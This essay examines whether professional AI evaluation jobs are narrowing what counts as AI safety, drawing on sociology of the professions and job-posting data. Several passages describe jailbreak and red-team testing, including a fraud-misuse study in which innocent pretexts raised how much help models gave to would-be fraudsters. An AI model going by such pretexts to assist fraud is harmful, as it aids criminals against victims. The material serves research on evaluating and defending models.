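# How professional evaluation roles shape what counts as AI safety work

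## Evaluation jobs and the dispute over what AI safety is

AI evaluation is the planned testing of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can get it to do. Developers have to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they cannot fully predict a new model's abilities. Those abilities come from training on vast amounts of text, and nobody programs them by hand. Since about 2023, this testing has grown into an occupation with its own employers and job titles, and the results inform companies' decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

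Evaluators generally describe their work as AI safety. Critics suspect that evaluation is becoming the main thing people mean by AI safety, and that people are paying less attention to harms that are hard to test for.

### Who evaluates, and with what tests

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic employ first-party evaluators to test their own models. Third-party evaluators work outside these companies, some of them for governments. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its safety evaluation team as among the largest in the world. Other third-party evaluators work for non-profits such as FAR.AI, or for specialist contractors such as the security firm Pattern Labs.

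Evaluators' simplest tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule. Every model gets the same questions, so evaluators can compare scores. Red teaming is less structured, with people or automated attackers deliberately provoking a system to find its failures before others do. Much red teaming is now jailbreak testing. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares how well models' safeguards resist widely accessible jailbreaks in two areas, offensive hacking and weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive).

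Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could give serious help with something harmful in the first place. The most elaborate of them use human participants. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where beginners attempted five tasks modelled on the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Such studies measure harmful capability uplift, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines as the change in a person's ability to carry out malicious tasks with a frontier model, relative to existing public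 tools.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), practitioners at Pattern Labs, recommend establishing who will use an evaluation's result, and for what decision, before writing any test questions. The evaluator then builds a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. From this the evaluator derives the capability that would make a critical difference to such a person, and then a threshold at which the capability becomes dangerous. In their worked example, an official worries about AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure by software developers who work there. The evaluator ends up testing whether a model can, 10% of the time, write code that spreads through a network and does damage. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds that are reasonably convenient to measure and that let experts agree on whether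 the results meet them. The procedure is hard to apply to a threat that yields no such threshold.

Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach at the UK institute in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They wanted to know how much useful help a language model gives a fraudster beyond what is already on the web. They based their risk model on UK fraud law and incident records, and divided fraud into six stages: planning, researching the target, faking an identity or document, engaging the victim, evading detection, and scaling up. Working with police and policy experts, they chose three crimes (romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft) and imagined three types of criminal for each, from a lone amateur to an organised group.

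For each of the nine combinations, the team wrote two versions of a conversation with twelve fixed prompts, two per stage. One version states the criminal purpose openly, and the other gives an innocent pretext for the same requests. They tested fourteen models on these conversations, sometimes adding a simple jailbreak. This produced 1,674 conversations and 20,088 separate evaluations, and the team ran each of them five times.

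There were too many answers for people to read, so another model, GPT-4.1, graded them on two six-point scales that the team had developed with the experts. "Actionability" runs from refusal (1) through ready-to-use materials (4) to a tool that carries out the task almost unaided (6). "Information access" measures how far an answer goes beyond a basic web search. The team checked GPT-4.1's grades against those of human experts. On actionability, its agreement with the experts was 0.72, compared with 0.85 among the experts themselves, where 1 is perfect agreement. On information access, it did about as well as a human.

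Mai and colleagues conclude that models give fraudsters relatively little help unless someone works hard to get round the safeguards. On actionability, 88.5% of responses scored 2 or lower, meaning a refusal or generic material, as did 67.5% on information access. Only 5.6% scored 4 or above on actionability, though the figure was 22.5% for two models that others had retrained to remove their safeguards. The innocent pretext raised scores by about a point on average, and the simple jailbreaks made no detectable difference. However, about a quarter of responses scored 3 on information access, defined in the rubric as organising information more efficiently than manual research. Whether that counts as "limited" assistance is a judgement that more test runs would not settle.

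The study has other limits, most of which Mai and colleagues list themselves. It covers only text, although much reported AI fraud involves synthetic images and video. It relies on expert intuition instead of an actual comparison with web search. The attacks were low-effort, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so stronger ones have since replaced them. Scores from this kind of test also measure only how much help a hypothetical criminal would get. They don't measure how much fraud takes place, who loses money, or whether a bank could have stopped it, which are also safety questions under at least some definitions.

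### What "AI safety" covers

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) offer the broadest serious definition of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they hold that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. This definition, which they call the Safety Conception, covers bias, privacy and economic harm as well as bioterrorism and runaway AI. It excludes work on the legitimacy of algorithmic power, or on new forms of political representation that AI might make possible, because such work does not chiefly aim to reduce harm.

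Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept the definition if asked, yet the field often behaves as though it were false. They distinguish the manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, from the operative concept, which governs how they sort actual cases. In practice, many people in the field treat AI safety as mainly about catastrophe from future systems, which pushes bias and misinformation to the margin (the Catastrophic Conception). Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of identifying hazards and managing risk in built systems. On the strong version of that view, the Engineering Conception, work counts as AI safety only to the extent that it uses engineering methods. This excludes philosophical arguments about whether advanced agents would seek power and proposals to license large models.

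Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge these rivals by two purposes that a concept of AI safety should serve: explaining why the recognised research programmes belong together, and helping to reduce harm. On the first, they point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they were trained on, so a definition that separates the two hides their common cause. On the second, they compare a research community that ranks projects only by how much harm they can be expected to prevent with two others that also filter projects, one for catastrophe and the other for engineering. The filters can only remove projects that would otherwise have been chosen for the harm they could prevent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that catastrophic risks would get less attention without a filter by saying that such work would lose only its automatic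 priority.

The argument may be too neat, because it assumes that a community can rank projects by expected harm reduction with fair accuracy. That is doubtful for rare disasters involving systems that do not yet exist, and a standing commitment to preventing them may do better than case-by-case judgement. A merit ranking will also tend to favour work whose merit is easy to see. Harding and Kirk-Giannini remark that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess, and they note that safety research assumes one can, with enough information, measure whether a harm has occurred. Even the widest definition therefore requires harms to be measurable in principle, though it does not require that a test be available now.

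The case for a narrow term centred on catastrophe is partly practical. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction from AI, as saying that extinction risk and biased lending are different problems and need different names. Albergotti adds that no single agency or profession can deal with every effect of automation, and that bundling bioweapons with disputes over diversity exposes both to partisan fighting. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told him that the term had always been broad and that the UK institute was narrowing it. The term's history partly supports both sides. *Alignment and safety part one*, a post by a founding research director of that institute, says that people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015.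 Its author thinks they were trying to gain legitimacy by including matters such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing.

Safety engineers can make a separate case for a narrow definition. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) explains that in their discipline, a safe system is one free of unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. International standards use that meaning, and companies can demonstrate compliance with them. A term that covers every social good gives engineers little to design against. Fearnley and Habli do not insist on the older meaning, but compared with it, the concept has widened outwards to include systemic injustice and human extinction, and downwards to include milder harms such as reduced emotional wellbeing. Anyone who claims that AI safety has narrowed therefore needs to specify the baseline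 they are using.

### The thesis, and the case against it

The strongest version of the thesis holds that once evaluation is a career, employers hire people for the tests they can run, courses teach those tests, and funders and officials come to rely on the scores. On this view, a harm without a test has no specialist and is left out of reports, even if nobody has argued that it is unimportant. After some years, "safe" comes to mean "passed its evaluations", which is the only meaning new people in the field have known.

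That story contains three claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

The first is skew, meaning that safety work leans towards measurable tasks. Showing this would require counting what evaluators and other safety workers do and comparing it with a list of harms drawn up without regard to testing. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) offer a partial count in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*. Of the more than 125 papers they surveyed, 72 belonged to the benchmarking tradition, 13 to safety "evals" such as red teaming, and 4 to studies of what happens when people use AI in the real world. But they picked papers for variety, many benchmarks have nothing to do with safety, and the survey leaves out safety work that is not evaluation.

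A lopsided workload could coexist with a broad idea of safety. The second claim, that the skew changes what people count as safety, therefore needs evidence of changes over time in what funders accept as a safety project, what laws require and whom officials consult. The evidence from the UK institute is mixed. Fearnley and Habli cite an early government document that lists influence on democracy and systemic discrimination among the institute's concerns, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a later shift of its mandate towards national security. However, the UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet on two years of testing, still includes "human influence" alongside cyber security, biology and chemistry.

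The third claim, that professionalization is the cause, is the hardest to establish. The narrowing would have to follow the growth of jobs, training and credentials, go further where these are stronger, and not be explained by other causes. One such cause could be the movement concerned with existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, blame the focus on extinction for excluding researchers who approach safety from other angles. Another could be politics. *Alignment and safety part one* links the rebranding as "AI security" to attacks on "AI safety" as a partisan cause. A third could be researchers' preference for tractable problems, which is older than the occupation. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ended their search on 1 November 2023, the month in which the UK founded its institute, and the largest group of the 383 papers they reviewed dealt with noisy data and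 outliers, a problem well suited to measurement.

The best argument on the other side is that people favour measurable tasks for good reasons. Tests give feedback. Red teamers find concrete failures, as Burden and colleagues observe, and developers can train these away. Tests also let outsiders check a company's assurances, whereas an essay on the risks of AI may leave them with only the author's word. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the UK institute concedes that the length of task a model can complete is an inexact predictor of performance, but uses this measure because it reveals trends. Even narrow coverage can be informative. The *AI Security Leaderboard* concentrates on the areas where developers have put most effort into safeguards, on the reasoning that if those fail, the rest probably fail too.

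That inference works in only one direction. A model that reliably refuses weapons requests may still do badly elsewhere, and a red team that finds no problems has not shown that none exist. The checking is also less open than the defenders suggest. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes assessments as frequently opaque, and Mai and colleagues, for understandable reasons, release their prompts and detailed rubrics only to verified researchers. Still, the defenders' view leads to a prediction that the thesis does not. If evaluators are testing what they can for now, they should test a wider range of things as methods improve. The uplift trials are an early sign of this, because they measure how people perform tasks, while earlier tests measured only a model's answers.

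## What theories of the professions predict

Sociologists have studied how occupations gain authority over particular kinds of problems, and how that authority changes the way other people see those problems. None of their classic theories is about AI, but each implies predictions about what evaluators will do as their work becomes established. Some of these predictions support the idea that professionalization narrows AI safety, and others suggest the opposite.

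### How an occupation claims a problem

Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, examined the histories of eighteen occupations and found that the established professions had typically developed in the same order. First, people start doing the work full time. Early practitioners worry about standards and set up a training school, which eventually joins a university. Teachers and activists then form associations, first local and later national. Legal protection, such as a licence, comes towards the end, and a formal code of ethics usually comes last. AI evaluators are still early in this sequence.

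A school needs a syllabus and an association needs a rule about who can join, so creating either forces practitioners to decide what their core tasks are. If professionalization narrows AI safety evaluation, evaluators' accounts of their own job should become more explicit and more restrictive as courses and membership rules appear. If those accounts were just as narrow before, the sequence of professionalization explains little.

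Wilensky doubted that many occupations would complete the route to professional status. In his retrospective *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980), he complained that readers had overlooked the article's most original point. He had argued that an occupation has the best claim to exclusive authority when its knowledge is neither so general that lay people already have it nor so specific that someone can easily program it. The public sees long training as necessary partly because practitioners learn some of the craft only through supervised practice.

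Much of the work of running a benchmark can be programmed. In the UK institute's fraud study, Mai and colleagues already used GPT-4.1 to do the grading. On Wilensky's account, evaluators who want lasting authority should therefore move from fixed tests towards work that requires judgement, such as building threat models, designing experiments and interpreting ambiguous results. Professional ambition would then broaden the work, or at least make it less mechanical, which is the opposite of what critics fear.

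Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), focused less on the steps an occupation goes through than on the work itself. His central concept is jurisdiction, an occupation's accepted claim to define and handle a kind of problem. He divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. In diagnosis, a practitioner sorts a messy situation into a category the profession recognises and discards irrelevant details. Treatment is what the practitioner then does or prescribes. Inference is the reasoning that leads from diagnosis to treatment when the link isn't obvious, as when a doctor weighs conflicting symptoms. Treatments also influence diagnoses, since a profession has little use for a category of problems it can't treat.

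An AI evaluator makes a diagnosis by deciding that a model's answers amount to, say, serious help with a cyberattack. The treatment might be more training, a filter on the model's outputs or a delayed release. Abbott's theory suggests that evaluators' categories of risk will come to match the remedies available to developers. Jailbreaks fit better than mass unemployment, because a developer can train a model to resist jailbreaks but no change to a single model would fix mass unemployment. Anyone testing this would need to record whether a developer could fix each harm and whether a test for it exists. Otherwise they could mistake a preference for fixable problems for a preference for measurable ones.

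Abbott also treats the professions as a system in which each depends on what its neighbours do. A review of his book, also called *The system of professions*, describes occupations competing for jurisdiction over solvable problems. When one occupation gives up a problem, another can take it over. Evaluators could therefore drop some harms from their work without narrowing AI safety as a whole, provided that economists, lawyers or product-safety engineers dealt with those harms. To establish that a harm is no longer part of AI safety, one would have to show that evaluators ignore it, and also that either nobody of comparable standing handles it or officials and funders no longer regard the people who do as working on safety.

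### Why organisations and definitions become alike

In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) ask why organisations in the same field grow so similar. They argue that the state and the professions have replaced market competition as the main force behind bureaucracy, and they describe three pressures that make organisations alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and other organisations that control resources. Mimetic pressure arises when organisations are unsure of their goals or methods and copy one that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members take the same courses, move between the same employers and bring the same ideas of good practice with them.

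If normative pressure shapes AI evaluation, companies, government institutes and contractors should end up running much the same tests even where their responsibilities differ. The tests should be most alike among organisations that recruit from the same courses and from each other.

Resemblance alone would prove little, however, because conditions in AI evaluation also favour imitation and coercion. Methods are uncertain, a few organisations are prominent enough to copy, and governments and large funders have considerable influence. The timing of changes could help separate these causes. Coerced similarity should appear soon after a rule or funding condition and cover roughly what it specifies. Imitation should follow the publication of a well-known test, regardless of who works at the organisations that adopt it. Normative similarity should follow staff moves, with a team changing its tests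 after hiring people from elsewhere. Researchers would need career histories as well as lists of tests to check this.

Professions also compete over definitions. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, uses the term "boundary-work" for how scientists attribute selected characteristics to science so that it contrasts favorably with whatever they want to exclude. His main example is John Tyndall, who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian England. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when his rivals were clergymen, and as pure, abstract theory when they were engineers and mechanics, who had built the railways and telegraphs without much help from scientists. Science is both of these things, so Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith for choosing the description that served his purpose.

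Gieryn identifies three goals that make boundary-work likely. An occupation may want to expand into territory that others claim, to monopolise authority by labelling rivals amateurs or pseudoscientists, or to protect its autonomy by placing blame elsewhere. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists kept out the phrenologists, who believed that bumps on the head revealed a person's character. George Combe, the leading phrenologist, failed to get a university chair or a phrenology section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Physiological psychologists later took up some phrenological ideas without accepting Combe as a colleague. Gieryn's example of protecting autonomy is a 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, written when the government wanted to restrict scientific communication for fear of helping the Soviet military. The panel described university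 research as basic science, and so not a significant source of Soviet weapons technology. It also described this research as vital to American technology, and so deserving of more money.

By analogy, evaluators should describe AI safety differently to different audiences. They might stress rigorous measurement when comparing themselves with philosophers or campaigners, and catastrophic stakes when comparing themselves with ordinary software testers. After an incident, they might emphasise that they only measure models and that somebody else decides whether to release them. Comparing what the same organisation tells funders, legislators and journalists could reveal this pattern. Another sign, based on the Edinburgh case, would be evaluators adopting tests for bias or manipulation while treating the researchers who developed them as outsiders.

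Such evidence would help test whether people's idea of safety is changing, but it would not show that evaluators are causing the change. The dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Alondra Nelson over the term "AI safety" was also boundary-work, and neither is an evaluator by occupation.

### Why exposed professions turn to numbers

The historian Theodore Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, argues that heavy reliance on numbers is more often a sign of weakness than of power. In his account, researchers and officials insist on impersonal rules when others distrust them. Experts who have to convince strangers can't rely on skill and shared understanding, as members of a small, close-knit group can, so they need methods that strangers can check.

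In the 1920s and 1930s, some leaders of American accountancy argued that figures alone often mislead, that accountancy is an art of interpretation, and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgement. Regulators wanted standard categories because they feared that investors would otherwise lose confidence in company accounts. The accountants largely lost, and had to set up their own standards board to stop a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, from dictating everything to them. Porter suggests defining an elite as those entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest. By that definition, a profession that is allowed to calculate but not to interpret its numbers is fairly weak.

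His other main case is cost-benefit analysis, which US Army engineers developed before economists took it over. A 1936 law required the Army Corps of Engineers to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction began. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked public dams and canals, sent representatives to congressional hearings to attack the Corps's figures. They rarely won, but they made it very difficult for the Corps to defend its discretion. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, caused worse trouble. Both agencies wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, and their different methods of measuring benefits gave contradictory answers. The political fight lasted more than a decade. To prevent another, officials moved towards uniform methods and brought in economists to apply them.

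AI evaluators have similar reasons to prefer numbers. Their findings can embarrass or delay large companies, and they have to convince people who can't inspect the models. Porter's theory predicts that evaluators will rely most on standard scores when their audience is hostile, and use more judgement when they advise colleagues who trust them. It therefore predicts that a company's internal discussion of a model will cover more than its published report. It also predicts that disagreements between evaluators will lead to demands for a common test, much as the Kings River dispute did.

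This is a serious difficulty for the claim that professionalization causes narrowing, which implies that narrowing should be greatest where training and credentials are strongest. Porter's history suggests that it should be greatest where evaluators lack the standing to get outsiders to accept their judgement, in which case more professional authority might reduce it. The ideal test would compare evaluators with strong and weak credentials who face equally suspicious audiences. Such cases will be hard to find for now, because new professions tend to be both poorly established and widely distrusted.

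Measurement also affects the people and organisations being measured. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting, observed that auditors can rarely inspect everything an organisation does, so they often check its internal controls instead. Organisations respond by producing the records and procedures that auditors need, which makes them auditable without necessarily improving their performance. For AI, Power's argument predicts that developers will write more policies, thresholds and test logs, and that outside evaluators will increasingly check whether a company followed its own process. Readers could test this by counting how many conclusions in the evaluators' reports concern the company's paperwork and how many concern its system's effects on people.

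The sociologist Wendy Espeland has studied what happens when people put unlike things on a common scale. She and Mitchell Stevens call this commensuration in *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998). It makes comparison possible but removes whatever the scale does not represent. Espeland studied a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded land belonging to the Yavapai, a Native American people. Many of them objected to any calculation that treated their land as tradable for other benefits. According to a Wissenschaftskolleg (2014) profile of Espeland's work, people also use the same university ranking position for completely different kinds of decision. A single safety score could similarly inform a company's choice of supplier, a regulator's priorities and a parent's decision about a chatbot, although they worry about different harms.

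In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), a study of American law schools, Espeland and Michael Sauder described a further effect, reactivity, which is the tendency of people and organisations to change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. Law schools moved money towards things that counted in the rankings, and some gave temporary jobs to their own graduates to improve their employment figures. If AI developers react in the same way, their models should improve more on published tests than on comparable tests the developers have not seen. But a developer that fixes real weaknesses to raise its score has become safer in that respect, so a critic would still need to show that other safety work suffered.

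*Undone Science* (Frickel et al., 2010) uses its title term for research that nobody funds or completes although social movements or civil-society groups say it is needed. Most studies that don't exist are no loss, so anyone who calls a missing AI evaluation undone science should be able to name a group that asked for it and explain why the work went without money or staff. A good case would also include a feasible method, since research can be missing simply because nobody knows how to do it.

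### The case for professional evaluators

Many people who want evaluation to become a profession hope that this will make evaluators more independent and competent. NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023), in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, propose that the law require a licensed professional, whom they provisionally call an AI Architect, to sign off on certain AI systems. The architect would check the data, follow best practice and give honest explanations of a model to the people it affects. These duties would override the employer's wishes, and the law would protect architects from dismissal for carrying them out. Architects who failed in their duties could face negligence claims and lose the right to practise.

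NiFhaolain and colleagues compare this role with that of an in-house solicitor, who has one client but still owes duties to the public. They contrast it with the role of an "ethical lead", whom a company can ignore or make redundant. They also found that 69 of the 229 regulated professions listed for Ireland require insurance against claims for professional failures. All 69 involve risks to health, safety or rights, and AI systems can also create these risks.

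If this view is right, evaluators with professional protection should report more unwelcome results than colleagues without it. They should also raise harms that their employers never asked them to test for. Doctors order standard tests but are also expected to notice other problems, and an evaluator could likewise run a benchmark while looking for problems it doesn't cover.

Personal liability could have the opposite effect, though. Under the proposal, architects would have to justify their decisions to experts in the same field. The safest defence might be to show that they had run every recognised test, however little those tests revealed. Porter notes that American accountants keep their opinions out of printed accounts partly because investors could sue over a favourable opinion that proved wrong. Whether a profession encourages judgement probably depends on whether its rules protect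 people who use it, not just on whether it licenses its members.

### Rival explanations

Even if evaluators concentrate on measurable tasks, professionalization may have little to do with it. The table lists five other explanations and the evidence that would favour each.

| Explanation | Why evaluators would favour measurable tasks | What would distinguish it from professionalization |
|---|---|---|
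| Commercial demand | Clients pay for results they can show to customers, insurers or investors | The same evaluators test for different harms when their clients change |
| Regulation | Laws and standards specify particular tests or documents | Coverage changes soon after a new rule, and differs between countries even where evaluators have the same training |
| Funders' preferences | A few large funders choose the risks they care about and want visible progress | Grants shift before jobs and courses do, and similarly trained evaluators with different funders study different harms |
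| Backgrounds of recruits | Machine-learning and security specialists bring methods they already know | People choose the same kinds of test before and after becoming evaluators, and don't converge with colleagues from other fields |
| Scientific progress | Researchers begin with what they know how to measure | Coverage widens as methods improve, at about the same pace inside and outside the occupation |

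In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts about AI assurance, the business of measuring and communicating whether AI systems can be trusted. The interviewees saw regulation as a significant driver of professionalization, and thought market incentives could also drive it as governments deregulate. Some felt that technical standards limit the process and outcomes of assurance, while others welcomed the consistency. Fifteen people's expectations are weak evidence about causes, but in at least one case a rule clearly created the work. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, so auditors there measure bias, and would presumably do so whatever their professional training.

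The interviews also suggest why the explanations are hard to separate. A law can both create jobs for evaluators and specify their tests, in which case narrow testing and professionalization would grow together without either causing the other. The most informative cases would have only one of the two, such as a mandatory test that companies' ordinary engineers carry out, or a well-organised group of evaluators whose tests no law specifies.

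Commercial demand and professionalization can also conflict. Wilensky found that professionals who orient themselves towards clients are less subject to control by their colleagues. A contractor who tests whatever a client wants may therefore reflect weak professionalization. By contrast, a contractor who refuses to certify a system after running only the client's preferred tests would be acting much as the traditional model of a profession predicts.

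A simple check is to look for harms that are easy to measure but that evaluators neglect. If such harms are common, measurability can't be the whole explanation, and the preferences of funders, clients or governments become more likely explanations. Difficult measurements that evaluators make anyway are just as informative. The biology trials with novices were slow and needed many participants, but researchers ran them because they were worried about biological weapons. This suggests that the perceived importance of a threat can outweigh the inconvenience of testing for it, at least when someone will fund the tests.

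Another check is whether safety research narrowed before evaluation jobs became common. If it was just as skewed towards measurable problems then, those jobs cannot have started the skew. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of work up to late 2023 suggests that the narrowing came first. Job titles are an imperfect way to date the occupation, because people may do the work full time for years before employers agree on a name for it. The first full-time posts, whatever employers called them, would be a better marker.

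Even if the skew began early, professionalization could help sustain it. Courses, hiring criteria and certificates can preserve a habit after the original reason for it has disappeared. Evidence for this would be evaluators continuing to use the same narrow set of tests after better methods, and funding to use them, had become available.

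## Job titles and job postings

Employers who advertise safety work have to name the job, list its duties and state the skills they want. If evaluation is crowding out other kinds of safety work, postings for evaluators should make up a growing share of safety job postings. Several people have counted safety jobs, but each count measures something slightly different from that share.

### What the job boards count

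The largest dataset comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a job board. Its staff choose jobs they think could help reduce the largest risks from AI, and tag each with its main skills. Between March 2023 and March 2026 they listed 3,654 jobs in AI safety and security at 540 organisations. They tagged 43% of the jobs with research, 24.4% with policy, 20.7% with software engineering and 18.7% with information security. Many had more than one tag.

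The mix depends heavily on the employer. The table covers fewer than half of the postings because it leaves out many organisations that are hard to classify, especially small companies.

| Employer | Postings | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | 645 | Information security 48.7%, software engineering 39.2%, research 37.1% |
| Non-profits | 440 | Research 46.6%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
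| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 54.9%, research 48.2%, software engineering 23.6% |
| UK AI Security Institute (included in the row above) | 215 | Research 54.4%, policy 39.1%, software engineering 33% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 85.6%, policy 22.3%, information security 19.7% |

The UK institute appears to want software engineers more often than other public bodies, which wanted them in only 11.7% of their postings. This fits an organisation that builds and runs tests, although it still sought policy skills more often than software engineering.

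None of these tags names a safety topic, however. A job tagged "research" might involve jailbreaking a model, studying its effect on employment or proving theorems about it. Information security usually means protecting a company's computers and model files from thieves, but Anthropic also wants security-testing experience from the people it hires to test its models by attacking them. The "information security" tag could therefore cover both an evaluator and someone who guards servers.

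The choices of the board's staff also affect the figures. According to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, the board listed an average of 63 AI jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, but its staff had also become better at finding jobs. The board showed rising demand for policy skills after mid-2023, around the time that 80,000 Hours moved AI governance to the top of its career rankings. Employers may have wanted these skills more, or the board's staff may have looked harder for policy jobs.

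80,000 Hours tagged 52.4% of 349 leadership roles with management, but only 8.6% with research and 2.9% with software engineering. If these roles are typical, organisations rarely choose leaders for their skill at building tests, and evaluators would have to influence the definition of safety indirectly. But the tags record only the most important skills, so some of these leaders may know a good deal about testing.

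*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) avoids the problem of hand-picked listings by using leading AI companies' own hiring pages. It examined roles open in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson had no separate category for safety, so they counted safety research jobs with all other research jobs. They also warn that one listing might produce ten hires or none.

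AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 jobs that were open on 17 June 2026 at eight AI safety organisations. Only 6% were accessible to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. 80,000 Hours had found that jobs for people with one to nine years' experience dominated its board, but the two sources define experience differently. The snapshot sorts jobs by seniority, not topic, but if it is right, safety organisations mostly hire people who have already learned their methods elsewhere. That would give some support to the idea that the preference for measurable problems comes from recruits' backgrounds and not from the evaluation profession itself.

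### Looking for a count by topic

The founder of AI Safety Careers, another job board, says that hiring for evaluations, red teaming and "preparedness" is growing very fast, and warns that anyone who searches only for "AI safety engineer" will miss 90% of the market. The founder gives no counts to support either claim.

AI Safety Careers' *AI Safety Jobs* listed 237 roles in 2026, most with a one-line description. Of the first 20 descriptions, 12 mention evaluation, testing or red teaming, but in about half of those 12, evaluation is incidental. One job, for example, involves developing "and evaluating" methods of probabilistic inference, which is ordinary research. Evaluation therefore accounts for 60% of the sample if incidental mentions are counted and about a third if they are not. These figures are rough, and 20 jobs are far too few to show a trend.

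The list shows how loosely people use the label "AI safety". It includes a marketing intern, an engineer who will work on sensors for self-driving cars at Bosch, and a cloud infrastructure engineer at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models for catastrophic risks. For the last job, METR (2026) requires eight years' experience in cloud infrastructure but lists "familiarity with the wacky world of AI safety" only as nice to have. The job exists because METR runs evaluations on a large scale. Anyone counting safety jobs has to choose whether to classify it as safety work, evaluation work or ordinary computing.

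The most promising source for a proper count is a job board run by Hannay (2026), who collects listings daily from 94 companies and sorts them by discipline. Across 500 jobs that had opened and closed, the median listing stayed up for 46 days. The median was 19 days for post-training (the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour), 41 for alignment and interpretability, 47 for evaluations and benchmarks, and 52 for red teaming and safeguards. Red teaming jobs may stay up so long because good candidates are scarce, or because employers leave an advertisement up while they hire several people. Evaluation and alignment jobs stay open for about the same time, so there is little evidence here that employers treat evaluators differently.

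These figures are durations, though, not numbers of jobs. Hannay's data are free to download, and monthly job totals for each discipline would show whether evaluation is growing faster than alignment. They wouldn't show evaluation's share of all safety work, because the board leaves out policy, governance and research on social effects.

### Six advertisements, one duty at a time

The advertisements themselves give a better idea of the work. The following six, from different employers, list 31 duties or typical projects in total.

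- METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* lists five: running models on tasks, communicating results, building evaluation software, managing projects, and dealing with companies and regulators.
- AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* lists four projects: automating attacks on safeguards, building a benchmark for monitoring misuse, studying attacks and defences involving corrupted training data, and testing safeguards in order to write reports that guide their developers.
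- Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) lists seven. Five are forms of attacking products or building tests, one is creating metrics for how well the company detects abuse, and one is working with other teams to turn findings into improvements.
- Gray Swan's *Red Team Engineer* comes from a contractor that runs public competitions to break AI models. Its six duties are designing challenges, testing models for clients, delivering results on time, building tools to run the competitions, creating scenarios with other teams, and proposing new kinds of challenge.
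- OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* lists five: identifying new risks and ways to reduce them, building evaluations, setting research directions, contributing to guidelines for the industry, and designing red-teaming systems that reveal where safeguards need improvement.
- Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) lists four: researching ways to align models with human intentions, building controls in case alignment fails, studying what happens inside models, and helping product teams adopt the research.

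Suppose a coder must put each duty into one of five categories. Measuring means testing AI systems or building the tests, and fixing means making the systems safer or developing ways to do so. Theorising means explaining how systems behave or what risks they pose. Deciding means setting directions, standards or policies. Organisational work covers communication, coordination and administration.

The simplest rule is to classify each duty by the first activity it lists. Anthropic's work with other teams then counts as organisational, because the duty begins with collaboration. Under this rule, there are 16 measuring duties, 8 organisational, 3 deciding, 2 fixing and 2 theorising.

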